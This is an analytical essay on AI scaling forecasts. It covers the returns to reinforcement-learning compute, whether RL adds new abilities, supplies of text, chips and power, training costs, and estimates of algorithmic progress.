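In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to compute from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. The charts show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning (RL) raised it from about 33% to 66%, so at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. OpenAI's later model o3 showed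 a similar trend. Combining these results with older estimates for pretraining, Ord guesses that an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL compute.

RL was nevertheless a bargain at first, because developers started from so little. Khatri and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only 3.75% as much compute on RL for one of its first reasoning models as on pretraining. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase that takes RL from 1% of pretraining compute to 10% raises the total by about 9%. Once RL equals pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5 times (from 2 units to 11). He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning after GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. (Ryan Greenblatt also based a 2025 forecast on the scale-up of RL.)

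Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is thin, because OpenAI removed the compute figures from its original chart and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also steepen the curve. In Khatri's comparison, the best method improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as a widely used older one, though in much smaller runs than OpenAI's. Doubling the slope would be enough to remove the gap Ord found between RL and thinking for longer.

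Epoch AI agrees with Ord that many RL gains require a model to write more when it answers, but expects the cost of those longer answers to fall. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months.

According to 80,000 Hours, RL made up most of training compute by October 2026, so RL compute could no longer grow much faster than the total. Ord seems to have been right that RL could be scaled up cheaply for only a short time. But mathematics scores kept rising quickly through 2026, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from more RL compute and how much from better methods.

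### New abilities or more reliable ones

If RL only makes a model more consistent, its gains are limited by what the base model, the model before RL, could do with many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The table gives an invented example with two problems.

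| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

In this example, RL triples the usual score, but the model can now solve only one of the problems. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RL models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The base models' correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses, because when Yue and colleagues read those for the hardest school mathematics problems a base model had solved, they found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.

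Some longer runs gave a different result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, an earlier project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *KARL* (2026), which describes a system that searches for information, reports that its model's best result in two attempts beat the base model's best in 16. The *KARL* result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yue's crossover often came at many more attempts.

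Using tools might let RL expand what a model can do, since the model can learn something from one search that it needs for the next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested the base and RL versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 questions of this kind, with 64 attempts at each. The base model solved 77 and the RL model solved 81, gaining five and losing one. They conclude that RL taught new capabilities. But if each of those six questions had been equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On a control set of mathematics problems, the same two models also differed on six problems, three in each direction. The difference could easily disappear in a larger test.

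Cheng and colleagues found both effects in the same model. RL on mathematics usually raised the score for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons, says flatly that RL "does not expand" abilities, but its pass@k result comes from one run. Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each question. RL reduced the average number of strategies from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers. Such a strategy isn't necessarily new, because one that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

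Their mathematical model explains how both results could occur without any new strategies. Success over many attempts depends mostly on problems that a model solves very rarely. The model solves more of these problems if RL strengthens a rare but useful strategy, and fewer if RL suppresses it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) also warns against treating success over many attempts as a perfect measure of what a base model can do.

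Whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable may matter less for forecasting than the debate suggests. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time finishes about six jobs in a million, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 35% of them. If RL produced that improvement, it would have added no new ability at any single step, but a customer would see a model that can now do the job. The base model still limits what RL can achieve in principle, but for long tasks that limit is so distant that it is little help in forecasting the next few years.

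### Progress where answers are cheap to check

This suggests that progress should be fastest on tasks where software can check answers quickly and with little compute. Such checks make it possible to generate useful training data, and their speed and low compute use allow many attempts. Progress from pretraining on general text should be more even across tasks.

Scores in mathematics, science and coding fit the prediction well. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for people with doctorates. In 2024, o1, which OpenAI made by applying RL to a version of GPT-4, reached 70%, about the same as experts. In August 2025, the guide forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had saturated even FrontierMath's hardest tier. Bengio and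 colleagues found that AI improved most in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation.

There is much less evidence on tasks that are hard to grade. 80,000 Hours thinks that RL works there "at least a bit". Its example is o1, which improved at legal reasoning although OpenAI did not seem to have trained it specifically for that. Developers can also have a model grade answers, since judging a business strategy is easier than inventing one. This makes the prediction less precise, because a better grader would make some hard-to-check tasks easy to check.

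Experiments that change only the training are more informative than comparisons of released models. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not its performance on every other task. These results support Ord's idea that RL produces narrower gains than pretraining, at least for models of 12 to 14 billion parameters.

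Testing the prediction on public scores has two problems. When a task is hard to grade, it is hard both to train models on it and to measure their progress, so slow progress and poor measurement can look alike. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that passed automatic tests, which suggests that automatic tests and maintainers' judgments can differ a lot. Developers also put more effort into coding because customers pay for it, and that alone could produce faster progress in coding.

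Easy checking is not enough for AI systems to master a task either. Bengio and colleagues report that leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image, although software can easily mark the answers if someone supplies the correct number. The base model also has to succeed occasionally, and developers have to train it on the task. A better test would use tasks of similar difficulty and commercial value, half of them easy to check, and have experts grade all the results.

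### Whether a lack of data would stop an intelligence explosion

AI research includes work that is hard to check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running. This matters for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without much more hardware. Forethought, a research organisation, accepts that a lack of data could delay the start, because automating research may require new training material for many parts of the job. It argues that once the explosion has begun, a data shortage would slow progress, but progress would still accelerate.

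On this argument, better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data, so improving it doesn't depend on collecting ever more text. Its designers could reuse the same data in each experiment as they look for methods that learn from as few examples as people do. Such methods tend to work in other domains even when the trained models don't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, and transformers, first built for language, also handle images and sound.

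Forethought expects two difficulties along the way. First, once AI surpasses the best human experts, developers can no longer improve its data by collecting better human work, so AI would have to create better examples itself, perhaps by thinking for much longer. Second, AI would invent techniques that no human textbook explains. Current models understand transformers partly because people have written so much about them, and a few papers by an AI would be a poor substitute.

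The claim about acceleration depends on these handicaps being about the same at every stage. Suppose that successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If every stage takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. If the handicap instead multiplies the times by 1.5, then 2.25, then 3.4, each advance takes about 18 months and progress doesn't accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, for example that every new technique arrives without textbooks, but nobody has measured it. Checking the work might well get harder as it moves further beyond what people understand.

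Another objection is that the most important step, developing a learning method as efficient as a person's, has not happened yet. Transformer reports that AI will probably need new paradigms to achieve this. Optimists such as Forethought's Tom Davidson answer that human learning proves such a method is possible. That is true, but it doesn't show how long finding one would take. Forethought admits it is unclear how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved over time.

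After the explosion, AI would still have to learn thousands of ordinary jobs. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people recording their work for four months would provide about 300 years of experience of one occupation. It guesses that, with efficient learning, AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year. Companies might refuse to share such recordings, since their private knowledge often keeps them ahead of competitors. Forethought thinks high prices or exclusive deals would persuade enough of them.

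Forethought considers a shortage of compute a greater threat to an intelligence explosion than a shortage of data. If half of past software progress came from scale-dependent improvements, progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant. Forethought says this slowdown could very plausibly prevent the explosion altogether.

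## Counts of text, chips, power and other limits

Whether text or computing power will run short depends partly on things people can count, such as web pages, chips and power stations. But forecasters use the word "limit" for several things. One is a fixed bound: a test score cannot exceed 100%, and loss cannot fall below the irreducible loss, however much developers spend. Another is a shortage, where more text or chips would still improve the model but the developer cannot get them. A third is falling returns, where the inputs are available but each further unit improves the model less.

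Suppose developers can never find more than 400 trillion tokens of text and train a model with 20 trillion parameters on all of it. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.838, made up of the floor of 1.817, about 0.011 from limited model size and 0.010 from limited text. Without more text, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.011. Chinchilla's loss was 0.157 above the floor, so the formula implies that most of the possible gain comes before the text runs out. This is a long extrapolation, to nearly 300 times Chinchilla's training text, and a small change in loss can still matter a lot for rare skills.

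### Counting the public text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text people have written and when developers will have used all of it. The current version of their paper uses figures from 2024. They begin with the pages that Google indexes, about 250 billion, and take the average length of a page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

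250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes per page ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Each of these numbers is uncertain, so they ran the calculation many times, drawing each value from a range. The median was 510 trillion tokens. The 95% interval is very wide, mainly because the index could hold anything from 100 billion to 1,200 billion pages.

| Stock | Median estimate (trillion tokens) | 95% interval |
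|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |
| Images, converted to tokens | 300 | none given |
| Video, converted to tokens | 1,350 | none given |

They calculated the whole-web figure differently, from the number of internet users and how much each one writes, and use it as an upper bound on the indexed web.

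Much of the indexed web is of little use for training. From filtering experiments, they conclude that developers can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much loss of quality. But developers can also train a model on the same text several times, which they estimate multiplies the effective stock by up to five. The two adjustments roughly cancel. If developers kept 20% of the text and each token counted four times, the 510 trillion tokens would become about 400 trillion, close to the effective stock they expect in 2028.

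For demand, they combine two projections with equal weight. One extends the past growth of training sets, about 2.4x a year, from the 10 trillion or so tokens that the largest models used in 2024. The other starts from a forecast of training compute and assumes 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the text needed grow with the square root of compute:

D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 410 trillion tokens, nearly the whole effective stock. The median date for using the full stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. If developers train on more text than the ratio implies, as many now do, the date comes about a year earlier.

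The date when text runs out is less uncertain than the size of the stock, because demand growing at 2.4x a year would use up a stock ten times larger only 2.6 years later. The growth of the web has little effect on the date, since Villalobos and colleagues put it at no more than 10% a year. The forecast depends mostly on the assumption that developers' demand for text will keep growing at its past rate, which is an extrapolated trend in a mostly causal forecast.

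They also looked for other sources of text. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but using both would delay full use of the text supply by only about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate privacy, and rival companies hold the data separately. Paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

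### What repetition is worth

The allowance for repeated text comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. Villalobos and colleagues report that the maximum benefit of repeating text is equivalent to having between 3 and 15 times as much fresh text. They lower the upper figure to 5 because the highest gains need so many passes that no developer would pay for them. Muennighoff's formula assumes that every further pass helps, but less than the one before.

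In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. After too many passes over this text, a 300-million-parameter model began to overfit, which means that it memorised the text and got worse at predicting new text. Making the model larger also led to overfitting eventually, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues knew of the discrepancy and had left most of the runs that overfit out of their fit.

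Much of the problem came from a setting that developers rarely change. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed over 30 times the usual amount. Once they had tuned it, loss fell steadily with size (N is in billions of parameters):

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

On this fit, a 300-million-parameter model has a loss of 3.60, one with 1.4 billion has 3.47, and an infinitely large one would have 3.43. The 3.43 limit applies to one method on one small set of text. Kim and colleagues got below it by separately training as few as three 300-million-parameter models and averaging their predictions. They estimate that an unlimited number of these models, with settings chosen for the purpose, would have a loss of 3.27. If each model in the group could also grow, they estimate that the group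 would match the ordinary method with 5.17 times less text. They also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight, which kept 83% of the benefit and takes only one model's compute to run.

The ordinary method in that comparison already used the best number of repeats, so the saving comes on top of the allowance for repetition. If demand grows 2.4x a year, a 5.17x saving covers a little under two years of growth.

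Getting enough compute would be hard, though. At 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens suit a model with 10 million parameters. The 1.4-billion-parameter model was 140 times larger and was trained on the text eight times, so it took over 1,000 times as much compute as training the smaller model once. Training the same way on 15 trillion tokens, the size of the training set for Meta's Llama 3, would take about 7.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, several hundred times 10²⁶. Kim and colleagues extrapolate that their savings will persist with more text, but nobody has tried the method near that scale.

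### Whether the data wall arrived

The public stock of text was probably not used up in 2026. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, perhaps a tenth of the effective stock. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of theirs, so the largest sets could be bigger. Leading researchers have nevertheless claimed publicly that high-quality text is exhausted, a state they call "peak data". They could be right even if the public stock is not used up, because the estimate of that stock includes a lot of mediocre web text that developers might not want.

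The makeup of the text supply is also changing. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by the firm Graphite, which found that AI has generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025. The web can therefore grow without a proportional increase in human writing. Developers have started to buy text instead. In May 2025, for example, Amazon licensed the *New York Times* archive for training.

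Better selection of text can make up for having less of it. Stanford HAI considers Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, comparable on several tests with xAI's Grok 4, which is almost 90 times larger. That description is generous, because Stanford HAI's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78% on the mathematics competition AIME and Grok 4 scoring 93%, which means Olmo made about three times as many errors. Olmo Think is also a reasoning model, so its results are not due only to careful choice of pretraining text. Stanford HAI also reports that mixing synthetic text with real text can speed up pretraining five to ten times at scale, but does not produce a better final model than real text alone.

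METR's time horizons and Epoch's index both rose faster from 2024 than before, despite talk of a data wall, largely because of reasoning models trained with RL. In 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate at 10%, and in 2024 many people thought that gains from ever-larger models were already fading. 80,000 Hours thinks that RL has largely solved the data bottleneck. It reports that pretraining has grown somewhat more slowly since then, which it attributes to better uses for the compute rather than to larger models ceasing to help.

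This is evidence against forecasts of a slowdown by 2026, but not against Villalobos and colleagues, who gave a median date of 2028 and expected developers to find substitutes. It also doesn't settle how much a text shortage would slow progress, because outsiders can't tell whether a developer slowed down pretraining because it ran short of good text or because it found RL more profitable.

### How large a run the chips and power allow

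Chips are easier to count than useful text. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. The data centres that hold them can draw 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York state at its peak. The chips account for 11.8 gigawatts of this, and cooling, networking and other equipment account for the rest. These are estimates from sales figures and the chips' rated power, not meter readings.

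The table uses these figures to estimate what a training run of a given size would need. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, that training achieves 40% of this, and that a run lasts 100 days. Each chip then contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. It needs 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. The last column uses the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

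| Training run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Share of the world's stock, end of 2025 | Power | Text (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 0.2% | 50 MW | 18 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 2% | 500 MW | 58 |
| 10²⁸ | 2.9 million | 17% | 5 GW | 180 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 14 million | 85% | 25 GW | 410 |
| 10²⁹ | 29 million | 170% | 50 GW | 580 |

If nobody built another chip, the supplies of chips and text would limit training runs at about the same size. In practice, no developer could gather 85% of the world's chips, because competitors own most of them and many are in use running models for users. The text column is slightly too high for a developer who spends half the compute on RL. Halving the pretraining compute reduces the text needed by only 29%, because the text needed grows with the square root of compute.

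The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by about 4x a year. At that rate, runs take 3.3 years to grow from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁹. The stock of chips has grown nearly as fast, by 3.3x a year according to Stanford HAI. Three more years at that rate would bring it to about 600 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, and a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would then need 2.4% of them. So a single run is unlikely to exhaust the supply of chips this decade if it keeps growing.

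The growth of the whole stock is harder to sustain. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, Stanford HAI's figures for computing capacity rose 3.3-fold and those for power rose 2.65-fold. Chips therefore did about 25% more computation per watt, which fits the tenfold improvement Stanford HAI reports for leading chips over a decade. The figures show hardly any growth in the fourth quarter of 2025, possibly because some sales were not yet in the data. If power kept growing at 2.65x a year, AI data centres would need about 550 GW at the end of 2028 and 3,900 GW at the end of 2030, compared with the roughly 3,500 GW of electricity the whole world now uses on average.

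That growth therefore has to slow before the end of 2030 unless efficiency improves much faster than it has. The calculation doesn't give an exact date, and it still allows runs far larger than today's. Even if AI's total power stopped growing at 200 GW, a run using 5% of it could reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with chips no better than those of 2025.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip. Its expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, but a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could still suddenly stop most of the growth in computing capacity. Forecasters could not predict such an interruption from past growth.

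### What the runs would cost

Genewein and colleagues divide the growth in compute into two factors. Computation per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year, and investment in chips has grown about 2.5x. Their product, 3.75x, is close to the observed growth of the largest training runs. Algorithmic efficiency adds perhaps another 3x, so effective compute has grown about 11x a year, which they round down to 10x.

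Investment could be the first of these inputs to stop growing. According to 80,000 Hours, Amodei projected that a model with 300,000 times GPT-4's effective compute would cost about $10 billion to train, and at current trends developers could train one around 2028. 80,000 Hours considers this affordable because the largest technology companies earn $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit and AI models already bring in over $100 billion in annualised revenue. But if training compute grows 4x a year and chips get only 1.5x cheaper, the cost of the largest run would rise 2.7x a year, from $10 billion in 2028 to about $70 billion in 2030 and $500 billion in 2032. Revenue would have to grow almost as fast to pay for these runs.

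If investment levelled off, cheaper chips and better algorithms would still increase effective compute, but by 4.5x a year instead of 11x. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in the invented example at the start, it would advance at about 60% of its previous pace, or less if efficiency growth slowed too.

### How far physics lets chips improve

There is a minimum energy for some kinds of computation. Erasing one bit of information, which means forcing a memory cell to a fixed value whatever it held before, must release at least a certain amount of heat. This is Landauer's limit:

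E = k · T · ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 draws about 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so it uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 240 million times the minimum for one bit.

Chips may not be able to become 240 million times more efficient, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing a single bit, while one operation here multiplies or adds 16-bit numbers and passes through many logic gates. If an operation erased 1,000 bits, to take an illustrative figure, the gap would shrink to about 240,000. Chips also spend much of their energy moving numbers between memory and processor. A device that ran close to the limit would also be slow and prone to errors, because random heat would disturb its bits. However, the limit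 covers only erasure, so a computer that could undo every step might use less energy than the limit implies, because it would not need to erase its intermediate results. Nobody has built a practical computer of this kind.

Today's transistors will probably stop improving long before they reach the limit. But for forecasts to 2030, the remaining room for improvement matters less than how fast engineers use it up. At tenfold per decade, efficiency improves only about 3.2-fold in five years. At that rate, a chip technology with a hundredfold improvement left would keep improving for two decades, and one with a tenfold improvement left would do so for one. Some of the recent gains in speed came from using fewer bits per number, and these gains will end because a number can't have fewer than one bit.

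### Is scaling running out?

In November 2026 an expert panel gave a gloomier account in *AI Goes Mainstream*, the assessment that Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) publishes every five years. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired the panel. It claims that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for the most advanced models costs too much, according to *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026). The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

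80,000 Hours expects all the main drivers of progress to continue until at least 2028, with bottlenecks around 2030. Genewein and colleagues think growth could continue until at least the end of the decade, which they say would mean about 1,000 times today's effective compute. They consider it equally possible that the current approach will reach its limits by then. Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at the present rate or accelerate.

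The disagreement is smaller than the headlines suggest. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the panel's list of conclusions, which describes constraints on data and compute as "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". 80,000 Hours counts reasoning and longer thinking among its drivers of progress, so both expect much of the improvement to come from the same source. The panel also writes that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace is sustained, so it is not forecasting a plateau. The counts of text and chips support the panel's view that pretraining on ever more human text cannot continue for long, but they put the end nearer 2028 than 2026.

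The panel and 80,000 Hours disagree about money. The panel concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way", because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. 80,000 Hours points to AI developers' revenue. Both can be right for a while, since customers may pay for AI before they profit from it, but customers will not keep raising their spending indefinitely without a return. The size of training runs after 2028 therefore depends partly on whether AI is useful enough to its buyers, which we can't determine by counting chips.

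The counts also don't cover permission to build. Constantin reports that in the same month US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Developers may be able to build elsewhere, but a forecast based on chip factories and power stations would not have included those votes.

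## How past gains divide between compute, data and algorithms

Forecasters cannot count better algorithms the way they count chips and web pages, so they usually infer algorithmic progress from the gains that other causes do not explain. Economists studying productivity similarly estimate how much of a country's growth came from extra workers and machines, then attribute the rest to technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the comparison to AI, where researchers estimate how much capability should have risen from training compute alone and call the rest algorithmic progress. That remainder therefore includes the effects of everything they did not measure, such as better data.

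### Efficiency as a remainder

Ho and colleagues, whose method for combining benchmarks underlies the ECI, also used their capability scale for growth accounting:

C = k · ln F + b

C is a model's capability and F its training compute. The slope k is the amount capability rises with compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of:

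yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb/k)

Compute and recipes both improved every year, so a regression on all models can hardly separate their effects. Ho and colleagues instead estimated k from three families of four models each, all made by Meta. Models within a family differ in size but share a recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improved by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. These models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so a little over half of the progress came from efficiency and the rest from larger training runs.

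| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

A lower k raises the estimate in two ways. Compute then accounts for less of the progress and algorithms for more, and each unit of capability attributed to algorithms is equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, so their overall range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

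### From 3x to 60x a year

Anson Ho had also led the first large study of this kind for language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), which covered hundreds of models. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to reproduce the gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and put the total between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000x.

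In the 2026 Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho acknowledges the weaknesses of this work. The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting the resulting bias could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower, and Ho calls this a potentially devastating rebuttal.

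Other researchers fix a level of capability and track how much compute later models need to reach it. This measures how fast developers can catch up with an existing model, and it gives much higher estimates. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a 60-fold yearly gain. A few unusual pairs of models can dominate such estimates. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain repeated every month would multiply to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. The median is less sensitive to such outliers, and Epoch AI lists a median of 16x a year from Aaron Scher's 2025 work with this approach.

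Catching up can also take less compute because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. This is a gain of over 30x only if the compute used to train BERT is left out, as researchers usually do. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't give the developer of the best model a way to surpass it. A forecaster who multiplied the growth of the largest training runs by a catch-up rate would therefore predict far too much progress at the frontier.

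| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | Pretraining | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| The same study | Models with the best recipes | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| Scher's overall guess | Catching up to fixed levels | 20x | 2x to 200x |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

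Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of roughly 3x to 4x a year: Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using open models. Prices depend on how cheaply a finished model runs, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

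Post-training is the largest gap in these estimates because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI cites one estimate that the first reasoning models raised scores on some science and mathematics tests by about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. That estimate covers a single change, so it doesn't give a yearly rate of progress.

### Removing the innovations one at a time

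The statistical estimates don't show which inventions produced the gain. Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern transformer and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. They changed the activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input), the way the network represents word order, the step that keeps its internal numbers in a stable range, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

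Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the one from replacing LSTMs with transformers, gives 21.7x. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer directly with an LSTM, the gain was only 7.9x. The improvements evidently overlap, so multiplying the savings reported in separate papers would exaggerate their combined effect.

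The tests did not cover three improvements. Published estimates for these are about 2x for mixture of experts (a design in which each token passes through only part of the network), 3x for better datasets and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including them brings the total to about 76x. The 2024 study's figure was 290 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues think differences in scale can explain most of this gap. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each. The reducible loss fell with compute with an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. If a transformer uses compute C, the compute C_L that an LSTM needs to match its loss follows from those exponents:

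C_L^(−0.067) ∝ C^(−0.093), so C_L / C ∝ C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9x at a fairly high loss and 29x at a lower one. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2017, when transformers appeared, would give an advantage of about 77x. Ho's 2024 study attributed a 60x gain to the introduction of transformers.

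The gain from switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Chinchilla's also depends on scale. The two rules give similar losses for runs of about 10²⁰ FLOP but diverge at larger budgets. Using Hoffmann's formula for the loss, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023. Their equation gives a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴ FLOP.

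| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

Because gains multiply, their shares are calculated on a log scale, where a 100x gain counts twice as much as a 10x gain. In this reconstruction, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, whereas Genewein and colleagues had described algorithmic progress as mostly many small improvements that add up. The remaining gap to 22,000x is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, inventions nobody tested or errors in the extrapolation.

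### How far to trust the extrapolation

Much of that 88% comes from extrapolating two curves well beyond the experiments. The largest models tested used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 figure applies to runs about 100,000 times larger. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the progress.

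They also admit that someone might find better settings for LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so part of the transformer's advantage may come from researchers' greater experience with it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the bias towards large scales as conclusively proven, but these experiments are too small to support that claim.

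The share could also be an underestimate. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies with higher estimates, 7x for runs of 10²² FLOP and 20x for runs of 10²⁰ FLOP. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute. Epoch AI finds scale dependence plausible but not a sufficient explanation, because models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute.

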